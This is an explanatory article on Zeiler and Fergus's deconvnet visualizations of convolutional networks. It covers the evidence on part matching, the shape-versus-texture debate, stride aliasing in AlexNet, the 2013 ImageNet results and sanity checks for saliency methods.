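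Older recognition systems often had an explicit mechanism for matching parts, such as the eyes, between images. A convolutional network has none, but Zeiler and Fergus wondered whether it might match them implicitly. They tested this with five randomly drawn photographs of dogs facing the camera. The test appears only in the 2013 version, as do the shift and rotation measurements.

They covered the same part in each photograph, for example the left eye. For photograph i, let xᵢ be the list of activations in a layer before covering and x̃ᵢ the list afterward. The difference is

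εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ,

and the score adds up the disagreements over all pairs of photographs,

Δ = Σ H(sign εᵢ, sign εⱼ), with i ≠ j,

where the Hamming distance H counts the positions at which two lists differ. Suppose covering the eye gives the differences (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3) in one photograph and (0.4, −0.6, −0.1, 0.2) in another. The signs disagree in one position out of four, or 0.25 as a proportion. A low score means that covering the part changes the activations in a similar way in every photograph. The published scores are averages:

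| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that layer 5 establishes some correspondence between parts. They suggest that the scores in layer 7 are similar because the upper layers serve to distinguish breeds.

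Five photographs form only ten pairs, and each photograph is in four of them, so the pairs aren't independent. In layer 5, the ranges for the eyes are clearly separate from the range for random regions, but the range for the nose overlaps the random range. At most, this suggests an effect for eyes in frontal views of dogs.

Another, simpler explanation is that the left eye tends to be in about the same place in frontal portraits, and layer-5 feature maps preserve position. Covering the left eye would then affect the same part of the maps in every photograph, whether or not the network detects an eye. If the random squares were in different places, they would produce less consistent changes for that reason alone. Layer 7 is fully connected and no longer arranged by position, and the difference nearly disappears there. The paper reports no control that covers the same arbitrary spot in all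 five photographs, which would have tested this explanation.

Later work provides some independent support for the idea. *Do More Dropouts in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection* (2014) reports that Jonathan Long and colleagues studied tasks that require matching parts and found that features locate things much more finely than their receptive field sizes suggest.

### Does the network recognize shapes or textures?

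The pictures helped popularize the idea that a network combines edges into parts and parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this the shape hypothesis and cite the deconvnet pictures among the evidence for it. They also cite evidence against it, such as BagNets, which are versions of the ResNet-50 network with small receptive fields. A BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixels, less than a single first-layer kernel in AlexNet, cannot relate one side of an object to the other. It still has the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

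Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture, using images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Vogelsang and colleagues later used the same kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories, using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. All four networks had recognized the source photographs correctly. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the proportion that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

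AlexNet therefore classified images by texture in 57.1% of cases, a moderate bias and the weakest of the four networks. The bias also depends on the training and test images. ResNet-50 classified by shape in 81% of cases after training on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings. All the networks relied less on texture when Geirhos and colleagues made the test images by filling an object's silhouette with a texture instead of using style transfer.

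In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raise three objections to the method. The transferred textures include colors and pieces of contour, so they aren't pure textures. They also fill the background, which gives the texture category more of the image than the shape category. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

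Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. They smoothed the image to reduce texture, and cut it into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shapes such as an eye or a wheel.

| | Texture reduced | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Color removed |
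|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The columns are harder to compare than they look, though, because the manipulations differ in strength. By their measurements, smoothing leaves about half of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 might lose more accuracy if the smoothing were as drastic as the shuffling. They acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue and can add artifacts, such as the borders between shuffled pieces. Comparing people and networks within a column avoids the unequal strengths, and the gap between them is largest for local shape. They didn't include AlexNet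 among the twelve networks they compared.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the score that Geirhos and colleagues used, because a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They built a new test with separate shape and texture images, and measured how high the correct category ranks among all of a network's guesses. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original images. But they selected ten categories that are easy to recognize by shape and ten that are easy to recognize by texture, so the balance partly reflects their selection. Among 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to use both cues better.

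Part of the disagreement is over how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, so a picture full of bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as shape. A dog's eyes and nose would be a local shape by their definition, but many copies of them side by side could be a texture by Geirhos and colleagues' definition.

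On either definition, the deconvnet pictures support the popular account's claim that deeper units respond to larger patterns, including recognizable parts of objects. Its claim that the network then checks whether the parts are in the right arrangement is much less certain. People also kept nearly all of their accuracy on the 3 × 3 shuffle, presumably because a piece 75 pixels wide often contains enough to name the object, so that test doesn't settle the question. The pictures don't settle it either, because a unit for dog faces would produce the same projection whether the later layers used the face's position relative to the body or only its presence.

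## Were AlexNet's flaws real, and did the pictures fix them?

Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures to look for faults in AlexNet as well as to describe features, and they say what they found led to a better architecture. The modified network did make fewer errors, but it is much less certain that removing the faults caused the improvement, since Zeiler and Fergus judged the faults by eye and changed more than their diagnosis called for.

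### The diagnosis

Zeiler and Fergus describe AlexNet's first-layer kernels as a mix of "extremely high and low frequency information", with little in between. They attribute aliasing artifacts in pictures of the second layer to the first layer's stride of 4. In a caption, they say their own first layer has more distinctive features and fewer "dead" ones. They don't define or count dead features, but presumably mean kernels that never learned a clear pattern.

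They give no frequency measurements, so their claim of a gap in the middle frequencies rests on looking at 96 tiles. Tamura's measurements of his own AlexNet variants support part of the claim. In a network with clearly divided streams, the colorful kernels averaged 0.56 cycles per kernel and the gray ones 1.91, so one group is coarser than the other. But 1.91 is far below the 5.5 cycles of the finest stripes that fit on an 11-pixel grid, so "extremely high" does not describe a typical gray kernel in that network. The network could still have a few very fine kernels, so these averages don't refute the diagnosis.

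A smaller kernel also has fewer frequencies to cover, which leaves less room for a gap. Counting only whole cycles, a kernel 11 pixels wide can hold one to five, and a kernel 7 pixels wide can hold one to three. This may partly explain why the new first layer covers frequencies more evenly.

Zeiler and Fergus found another problem in their own network, though it is easy to mistake for a flaw in AlexNet. During training, a few first-layer kernels grew much stronger than the rest. They therefore capped each kernel's root-mean-square weight (the square root of its average squared weight) at 0.1. The program scales down any kernel that exceeds the cap, so a kernel at 0.25 shrinks to 40% of its strength but keeps its pattern. They call the cap crucial in the first layer, where the pixel values run from about −128 to 128.

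The confusion is easy to make because the figure in the 2014 version of the paper has four panels, but its caption still describes the five panels of the 2013 version, starting with the one in which a single kernel dominates. Anyone who matches the panels to the caption by letter will therefore mistake the picture of AlexNet's first layer for that one.

### How a stride of 4 produces aliasing

Suppose a kernel is tuned to vertical stripes with a period of 5 pixels, and the photograph contains such stripes. As the kernel moves to the right one pixel at a time, its response before the rectifier follows a cosine:

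1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1, …

At stride 4, the layer computes only the responses at positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20:

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1, …

The numbers are the same, but they now extend over 20 pixels instead of 5. The feature map contains broad stripes that aren't in the photograph. At stride 2, the responses at positions 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are

1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, 1, …

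This sequence completes two cycles in 10 pixels, so the period is still 5.

The stripes have a frequency of 1/5 cycle per pixel and stride 4 takes 1/4 sample per pixel, so the false pattern has a frequency of 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20 cycle per pixel. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the general formula, in which keeping every d-th value adds shifted copies of the signal's spectrum to the original. The copies overlap the low frequencies if the signal contains detail too fine for the new grid to represent. For a stride of s, that means stripes with a period shorter than 2s pixels, which is 8 pixels at stride 4 and 4 at stride 2.

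AlexNet's stripes are probably fine enough to cause aliasing. Tamura's gray kernels average 1.91 cycles in 11 pixels, a period of 5.8 pixels. If AlexNet's kernels are similar, many of those with vertical or horizontal stripes alias on the pattern they are tuned to. Stripes at 45 degrees just avoid this because their period along a row is 1.41 times as long, or 8.1 pixels, slightly above the 8-pixel limit for stride 4. The diagnosis is therefore plausible, and stride 2 removes this aliasing from the first layer's output.

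But it returns one step later, since both networks follow the first layer with rectification and max pooling over three neighboring responses, two apart. In the example, pooling turns both rectified sequences into

1, 0.31, 1, 0.31, 1,

and then starts again. These five values span 40 pixels in AlexNet and 20 in the Zeiler-Fergus network. In both cases, perfectly regular stripes have become an irregular pattern with a much longer period. The smaller stride makes this distortion finer without eliminating it.

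### Does aliasing lose information?

Zeiler and Fergus write that the new architecture retains much more information in its first two layers. They didn't measure this, and aliasing alone doesn't prove that information was lost.

Suppose a layer has stride 2 and two kernels, one that copies the left pixel of each pair and one that copies the right. For a row of alternating bright and dark pixels, one map is uniformly bright and the other uniformly dark. Both maps alias as badly as possible, but together they contain every pixel. Similarly, in the stripe example, a later layer could distinguish real broad stripes from false ones based on which kernel responded, because a kernel tuned to a period of 5 pixels hardly responds to a period of 20.

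Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, treat this mathematically for convolutions with a stride and without a rectifier. Let Θx be the list of all the responses of a layer to the input x. The layer loses nothing if there are positive numbers A and B with

A‖x‖² ≤ ‖Θx‖² ≤ B‖x‖²

for every input. Two different inputs then always give different responses, because their difference has a response of at least √A times its own size. Haider and colleagues express aliasing as terms that add up over all the kernels. In the two-kernel example these terms cancel, and A = B = 1. Where they don't cancel, the layer can still be invertible, and they prove that it is whenever the aliasing terms are small enough compared with the layer's total response at each frequency.

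AlexNet's first layer could in principle pass this test, because it produces about twice as many responses as the image has pixel values. With a stride of 4, there are 96 responses for every 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 pixel values. The 96 responses at one position can't determine all 363 values in the patch, but neighboring patches overlap, so their responses help determine the same values. In the Zeiler-Fergus network the ratio is eight to one, so its first layer could pass with far more dead or redundant kernels.

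In practice, AlexNet's layer very likely loses some information. The rectifier discards the negative responses. Most of the color kernels are coarse, so the layer may have no kernel that captures fine color detail at any stride. There is also little reason to expect the aliasing to cancel. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) notes that canceling it is hard unless the network also has a path that reconstructs the input, which classifiers often lack. The claim about information is therefore believable, but the pictures don't establish it.

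Some of the artifacts may come from the drawing method. The deconvnet can place copies of a first-layer kernel only at multiples of the stride, so a slanted edge can come out as a staircase, with 4-pixel steps at stride 4 and 2-pixel steps at stride 2. A second-layer unit also covers a square 51 pixels wide in AlexNet but only 27 in the modified network. The new pictures might look cleaner for both reasons, even if the layers had kept the same information.

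### The modified network

The remedy in the section on the diagnosis is a smaller first-layer kernel, 7 × 7 instead of 11 × 11, and a stride of 2 instead of 4. The section on results mentions a third change, a stride of 2 in the second layer. A fourth appears under training details, where Zeiler and Fergus explain that they replaced the restricted connections left over from AlexNet's two graphics cards with dense ones. (They name layers 3 to 5, although the restricted layers in AlexNet are 2, 4 and 5.)

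| | AlexNet | Zeiler-Fergus network |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer kernels | 96 of 11 × 11 | 96 of 7 × 7 |
| Stride in layers 1 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| First-layer feature maps | 55 × 55 | 110 × 110 |
| The same maps after pooling | 27 × 27 | 55 × 55 |
| Feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 13 × 13 | 13 × 13 |
| Multiplications in layer 1 | about 105 million | about 171 million |
| Connections | restricted in layers 2, 4 and 5 | dense, at least in layers 3 to 5 |
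| Top-1 validation error | 40.5% (replication) | 38.4% |
| Top-5 validation error | 18.1% (replication) | 16.5% |

Zeiler and Fergus trained their own copy of AlexNet for the comparison, and its error came within 0.1 points of the published 18.2%. This rules out the possibility that the new network won only because it had better code or longer training than the original. The gain of 1.6 points is also too large to be an accident of which images are in the validation set, since with 50,000 images the sampling error of either figure is about 0.2 points.

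Zeiler and Fergus report a gain of 1.7 points as a test result, but it is the difference between two validation errors, 18.2% for a single AlexNet and 16.5% for a single network of their standard design. Their results table gives no test error for either. Five AlexNets together had a test error of 16.4%, and five copies of the standard Zeiler-Fergus network reached 15.3%, a like-for-like gain of 1.1 points. The best test error was 14.8%, from a group of six Zeiler-Fergus networks, one of which had wider middle layers.

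### Which change helped?

No experiment in the paper changes one thing at a time. A network with 11 × 11 kernels at stride 2 would have isolated the effect of stride, and an AlexNet with dense connections would have isolated the effect of connectivity. Zeiler and Fergus also don't report whether their copy of AlexNet had the cap on kernel strength. If it didn't, that is another difference, and it could affect the number of dead kernels.

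The dense connections add about 1.1 million weights to layers 4 and 5. They also add some 187 million multiplications per image, nearly three times as many as the new first layer adds. Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much the extra weights help. When Zeiler and Fergus widened layers 3, 4 and 5 of their network to 512, 1,024 and 512 feature maps, they added about 7.5 million weights to those layers, and the top-5 error fell from 16.5% to 16.0%. It would be surprising if a seventh as many weights accounted for most of the 1.6 points, although the first extra weights may help more than later ones.

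This makes it likely that a good part of the gain comes from the first two layers. But that gain could still be due to the denser grid of responses or the extra computation, and not to reduced aliasing. The new network's top-1 training error is 33.1%, compared with 35.1% for the old one, an improvement about as large as the one on new images. A network would show this pattern if it lost less of its input or if it were simply larger.

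In the paper's other tests, Zeiler and Fergus changed the size and number of layers. Removing layers 3 and 4 from the copy of AlexNet raised its top-5 error to 22.1%, and removing layers 6 and 7 raised it to 22.4%, which they call a slight increase. Without all four, the error was 50.1%. They conclude that overall depth matters more than any individual section. The flaws in the first layer were therefore worth correcting, but they reduced AlexNet's accuracy much less than removing two of its layers would have.

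### Who won the 2013 challenge?

ImageNet's official ranking, *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), lists ZFNet behind two other teams in the 2013 classification challenge, though tutorials often name it as the winner. The table gives selected entries.

| Team | Entry | Top-5 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Several models, one with extra training data | 11.2% |
| Clarifai | Several models, original data | 11.7% |
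| Clarifai | One model, original data | 12.5% |
| NUS (National University of Singapore) | Networks combined with older methods | 13.0% |
| ZF (Zeiler and Fergus) | Five models with four architectures | 13.5% |
| Andrew Howard | Several models at different resolutions | 13.6% |
| OverFeat – NYU | Seven models | 14.2% |

The best NUS entry had retrained on the validation images, but the team's entry without that step, at 13.3%, also beat ZF.

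The mistake is understandable, because Clarifai was Zeiler's company and he was the only member listed for its team. In his description of the entry, he also wrote that a visualization technique based on deconvolutional networks made it clearer "what makes the model perform", and that he chose the architecture on that basis. The workshop program published by ImageNet (2013) lists him as the first speaker after the introduction and awards, and his talk has almost the same title as the paper. The 2014 version of the paper correctly places its model "some way short of the winner" and cites Clarifai.

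Outsiders can't check whether the pictures led to Clarifai's victory, though it is often taken as proof that they lead to better networks. The description of its network gives the number of parameters (65 million) and the training time (10 days on one graphics card), but not the kernel sizes or strides. Clarifai's single model had an error rate 4 percentage points lower than the published Zeiler-Fergus network's 16.5%. Even allowing for the different sets of images, the published changes can explain only a small part of Clarifai's lead over AlexNet.

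Howard's error was within 0.05 points of the ZF entry's, and his description mentions no visualization. He expanded the training data with more crops and color changes, tested each image in more positions and sizes, and combined networks trained at different resolutions. Visualization was thus one way to improve on AlexNet in 2013, but ordinary experimentation with the data worked about as well.

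### Smaller strides after 2013

Other groups soon adopted the change. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) compared several architectures under the same conditions. Its fast network kept AlexNet's 11 × 11 kernels and stride of 4, while the two slower ones used 7 × 7 kernels and a stride of 2. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which use even smaller 3 × 3 kernels and apply them at every pixel. That paper is mainly about depth. Its networks, with 16 to 19 weight layers, won the localization track of the 2014 challenge and came second in classification.

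VGG's first layer needs about 87 million multiplications, fewer than AlexNet's, because each kernel is so small. But with no stride to shrink the maps, VGG's second layer alone needs 1.8 billion, more than twice as many as all of AlexNet. A large first-layer stride was a sensible way to save computation in 2012, when training already took most of a week.

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, came closer to a controlled test. They trained versions of CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, on images of 96 to 224 pixels. Accuracy rose roughly in line with image width. When they used a larger stride and larger kernels for larger images, so that the first pooled maps always had the same size, most of the gain disappeared. They conclude that larger images help mainly because the deeper layers get larger maps, and only a little because the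 images contain more detail. When the images can't be enlarged, they recommend reducing the stride in later layers, which has roughly the same effect.

This supports a smaller stride, but for a different reason. On this account, the network benefits from computing its features at more positions, whether or not the old grid caused aliasing. The explanation doesn't fully apply to the Zeiler-Fergus network, where only the maps before the second layer are larger than AlexNet's. The maps in layers 3 to 5 are the same size.

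### Blurring before sampling

Measuring the harm from aliasing alone requires reducing it without enlarging the feature maps. The standard method in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes detail too fine for the new grid.

Interest in the method revived because of a different symptom. Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) that moving a photograph by a single pixel can drastically change a modern network's output, even if the network was trained on shifted images. Zhang illustrates the cause in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling the row in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting it by one position first gives 1, 1, 1, 1.

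Zhang splits pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second value. He adds a blur between them. The two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer together. For a convolution with a stride, he computes the responses on a denser grid, rectifies them, blurs them and then samples them.

Applied to the stripes with a period of 5 pixels, this means computing the responses at stride 2, rectifying them, averaging neighbors with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and keeping every second result. The values are

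0.50, 0.23, 0.33, 0.33, 0.23,

compared with 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 for a plain stride of 4. The average response is the same, so the map still registers that there are fine stripes here, while the false broad stripes are much fainter.

On ImageNet, blurring raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter. The network also gave two differently shifted copies of a photograph the same label more often, by up to 2.1 points. For comparison, moving to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, raised accuracy by 1.2 points and consistency between shifted copies by 0.6. Zhang had expected blurring to reduce accuracy, since it removes information. He attributes the gain to regularization, meaning that blurring keeps the network from fitting accidental details of its training images.

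Because the maps keep their size and the blur adds no learned weights, this is better evidence that aliasing does harm than the 2013 comparison, but it doesn't settle the question for AlexNet's first layer. Zhang left the first convolution of ResNet-50 unchanged because computing it at every pixel would take too long, so the gain comes from later layers. For AlexNet, he computed the first layer at stride 2, then applied a blur with a stride of 2. This raises the number of multiplications from about 105 million to 414 million, and stride 1 would take 1.6 billion. In some of his example photographs, AlexNet's confidence in the correct label fluctuates as the image moves and blurring steadies it, but he selected them as illustrations. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) uses the same arrangement in an AlexNet that judges how similar two images look.

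The benefit of blurring also depends on whether training included shifted copies of the images. On the small CIFAR-10 images, blurring raised the accuracy of a VGG network trained without shifted copies from 91.6% to as much as 93.2%. When training included shifted copies, as AlexNet's did, blurring lowered accuracy on shifted test images from 93.8% to between 93.2% and 93.7%, but made the network's labels more consistent.

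Blurring doesn't completely remove aliasing. Azulay and Weiss tested networks with Zhang's blur and found that they were stable for images like those in the training set. For atypical images, such as an object of unusual size or position, a shift of one pixel still changed the top label up to 20% of the time. They explain that blurring before sampling is enough only in a linear system, and that a rectifier can create new fine detail. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) presents a method that makes networks perfectly stable under shifts without any blur. It uses the network's responses to choose which sampling grid to keep. Adding a blur still improved accuracy. Sensitivity to shifts and degradation of the signal are therefore separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

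### The return of the large stride

A stride of 4 in the first layer does not seem harmful in itself, since later designers returned to it. In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues turned a ResNet-50 step by step into a new network called ConvNeXt. One step replaced the usual opening layers, 7 × 7 kernels at stride 2 followed by pooling, with 4 × 4 kernels at stride 4. Accuracy went from 79.4% to 79.5%.

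Both openings reduce a 224-pixel image to 56 × 56 maps, so this comparison changes the stride while keeping the later maps the same size, which the 2013 paper did not do. It is an imperfect counterexample because ConvNeXt's kernels differ from AlexNet's. They don't overlap, and the smallest model has 96 of them for the 48 pixel values in each patch. AlexNet also produces 96 responses for every 48 pixel values, but in ConvNeXt the 96 responses at one position can retain the whole patch without the neighboring responses. ConvNeXt also has no rectifier or pooling step directly after these kernels. At this stage, AlexNet's pooling leaves one position for every 8 pixels per side, whereas ConvNeXt, ResNet-50 and the Zeiler-Fergus network all have one for every 4.

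So AlexNet's stride was a problem mainly in combination with the layers after it. This fits Mishkin and colleagues' finding that map size matters most, and it means the denser early grid is more likely than reduced aliasing to explain the largest share of the 2013 improvement. No one appears to have tested this directly on AlexNet.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compare them with one another, use even larger strides. Turning each 16 × 16 patch into a list of numbers is the same operation as a convolution with 16 × 16 kernels at stride 16. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) reports that smaller patches consistently give better predictions across tasks, image sizes and architectures, if enough computation is available. According to *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026), the computation needed to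 compare every patch with every other grows with the square of the number of patches, and halving the patch width quadruples that number. In the paper's tests with 2 × 2 patches, a network built entirely on such comparisons needed about six times as much computation as the proposed alternative. As in 2013, a finer grid also means larger maps and more computation, so these results don't isolate the effect of aliasing.

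Other researchers do treat the patch grid as a source of aliasing. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) builds a transformer with filtered sampling in the patch step. It also enlarges the feature maps before each nonlinear function and filters them before shrinking them again, which addresses the objection Azulay and Weiss raised. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) does not change the trained network. It runs the same image through the network several times with the grid in different positions, then realigns the outputs and averages them, which takes one full pass per position.

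## Do the pictures show what a unit responds to?

The gray-square experiment is the most direct evidence that deconvnet projections show what a unit responds to. When the square covered the region shown in a feature map's projection, the map became less active. Zeiler and Fergus report this test only for layer 5, but they extend its conclusion to their pictures of layers 2 to 4.

Since the square hides everything in the region, the test supports the picture's location more than its appearance. A pencil drawing of the same region would pass too. Yet Zeiler and Fergus also make claims about appearance, for example that the projections exaggerate the parts of an image that distinguish categories, such as dogs' eyes and noses for one layer-4 unit. One way to check this is to project a different unit from the same photograph. The picture should change if it shows what a unit responds to.

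### The same photograph with a different unit

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, treat a projection as a function of the chosen unit and the information recorded during the forward pass. That information includes the switches and, for the gradient and guided backpropagation, the rectifiers' masks. Because the photograph is one that strongly excites the unit, the recorded information is also evidence about the unit, but only indirectly.

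Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the information recorded during that pass fixed. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. They did this for the pooled fifth layer and the last layer, which has one unit per category. The pictures from the three starting points barely differed, particularly in the last layer. They conclude that such pictures are poor direct descriptions of single units, especially deep ones.

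They compare the recorded information to the phases of the waves in an image's Fourier transform. Replacing all the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image recognizable. Switches and masks likewise record where the responses were, but not how strong they were.

The switches reveal more about the photograph than the masks do. Networks trained to reconstruct the input from AlexNet's output plus both switches and masks had 15% lower error than those given only the output and switches, and 46% lower error than those given only the output and masks. But the switches mattered least for the sharpness of the pictures. Rectifying the backward signal mattered most, followed by the masks. When the backward pass used both rectifier rules but put each value at the center of its pooling region instead of using the switches, the object was still easy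 to recognize.

The last layer's pictures can also be scored against outlines of the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the pictures to start a segmentation program on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known outlines. The score is overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The baseline starts the program from the same soft blob for every photograph.

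| Starting point (AlexNet) | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3% | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 75.9% | 48.3% |
| Fixed blob | 79.0% | 46.3% |

The deconvnet did about as well as the blob, so its pictures from the last layer don't reliably show even where the object is. The other two methods do locate the object, but mostly because of the masks. They also highlight whatever object the network detected, no matter which category one selects.

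For units in convolutional layers, much of the localization comes from the architecture, because a projection can't extend beyond the unit's receptive field. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a projection from VGG-16's last pooling layer covered a similar area when they replaced the kernels in the backward pass with random ones.

These results are weaker evidence against the original use of the deconvnet than they may seem. Zeiler and Fergus didn't project category units, and they chose nine photographs for each unit separately, so their pictures differ between units at least partly because the photographs do. The choice of unit also matters more in lower layers. In the first layer, the deconvnet draws the unit's kernel whatever the photograph, so the picture depends only on the unit. The networks may also differ. The deconvnet pictures in the 2016 paper were less sharp than those Zeiler and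 Fergus published, and Mahendran and Vedaldi couldn't obtain a copy of the Zeiler-Fergus network to find out why.

### Why the photograph shows through

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel argue that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation largely recover the input image. They start with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with random kernels, a rectifier, and an output layer with random weights.

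The argument is easiest to follow for guided backpropagation and a two-pixel patch with values (3, 1). The kernels in this example are (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), which point in all directions, as a large random set would.

1. On the way up, only (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1) respond positively to the patch.
2. On the way down, the forward mask blocks the signals to the other four.
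3. The backward rectifier removes negative signals, so any kernel that still contributes does so with a positive weight. If all four weights are 1, the sum of the kernels is (3, 1), which is the patch.
4. Choosing another output unit changes the weights. With many random kernels, however, the differences average out, and the sum still points toward the patch.

Doing this for every patch redraws the whole image. The gradient skips the backward rectifier, so positive and negative signals mix and the result looks like noise. The deconvnet skips the forward mask, so in the example it would add all eight kernels. They sum to (0, 0), so it doesn't recover the image in this network either.

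Max pooling changes that, because the switches have mostly the same effect as the missing mask. Unlike the mask, though, they send no signal to a positive response that isn't the largest in its pooling region. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may cause the odd texture in many deconvnet pictures.

The argument depends on small kernels, because the number of random kernels needed grows with the number of weights in each. For 3 × 3 × 3 kernels, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer, where every unit has a weight for every pixel, needs far more. In one comparison, such a layer with 70,000 units recovered the image less well than a convolutional layer with 64 kernels, even though the image had been shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

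Tests on a photograph of a tabby cat agreed with the theory. The random network had 256 kernels of 7 × 7 pixels at stride 2, the same size and stride as in the first layer of the Zeiler-Fergus network. Guided backpropagation reproduced the cat, while the deconvnet and the gradient produced noise. With max pooling added, the deconvnet reproduced the cat too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced fine detail. Units in an untrained network have no learned preference for cats, so a recognizable cat in a projection is not by itself evidence that a unit has learned to prefer them.

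In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. First-layer kernels that resemble Gabor functions hardly respond to smooth patches, so those patches disappear from the picture, and later layers filter out more. This is why the pictures from a trained VGG-16 leave out much of the background. The filtering happens in the convolutional layers, since a network with trained convolutional layers and random fully connected ones gave almost the same guided backpropagation picture as the fully trained network.

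The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, but the other two stayed nearly the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching between two randomly chosen categories also changed the gradient picture much more than the others.

The explanation for trained networks has a weak step. Nie and colleagues infer that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer must have nearly the same picture because their weights have nearly the same histogram. But a vertical and a horizontal edge detector can have identical histograms and still respond to different things. The measurements on 10,000 photographs don't depend on this step, but they concern category units. In lower convolutional layers, a unit combines fewer signals and its trained weights are unequal, so the averaging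 in step 4 is probably less complete and the picture depends more on the unit.

### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned the use of untrained networks into a general test. If a method explains what a network has learned, its pictures should change when random weights replace the learned ones. The main experiment used Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, and randomized its weights in 17 stages. A second test used small images of digits and clothing to compare networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels.

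The paper tested the gradient, the gradient times the input, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM (which shows where the last convolutional layer supports a category), and Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation. It also tested integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which combine the pictures for many noisy copies of the photograph. The gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed. The paper did not test the deconvnet, although people often cite it as evidence against that method.

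The paper compares the insensitive methods to an edge detector, which needs no trained network but can still highlight the object a viewer expects to matter. It also shows how edges can appear without training. In a network that sums the rectified responses of one random 3 × 3 kernel, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine responses around it are positive. The pattern of positive responses is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge.

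Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) ran a similar test in *When Explanations Lie*, and the deconvnet failed it. They used 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, and randomized the weights from the last layer down. Among the tested methods that modify the gradient's backward rules, the only one that passed was DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on an image with its activity on a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass.

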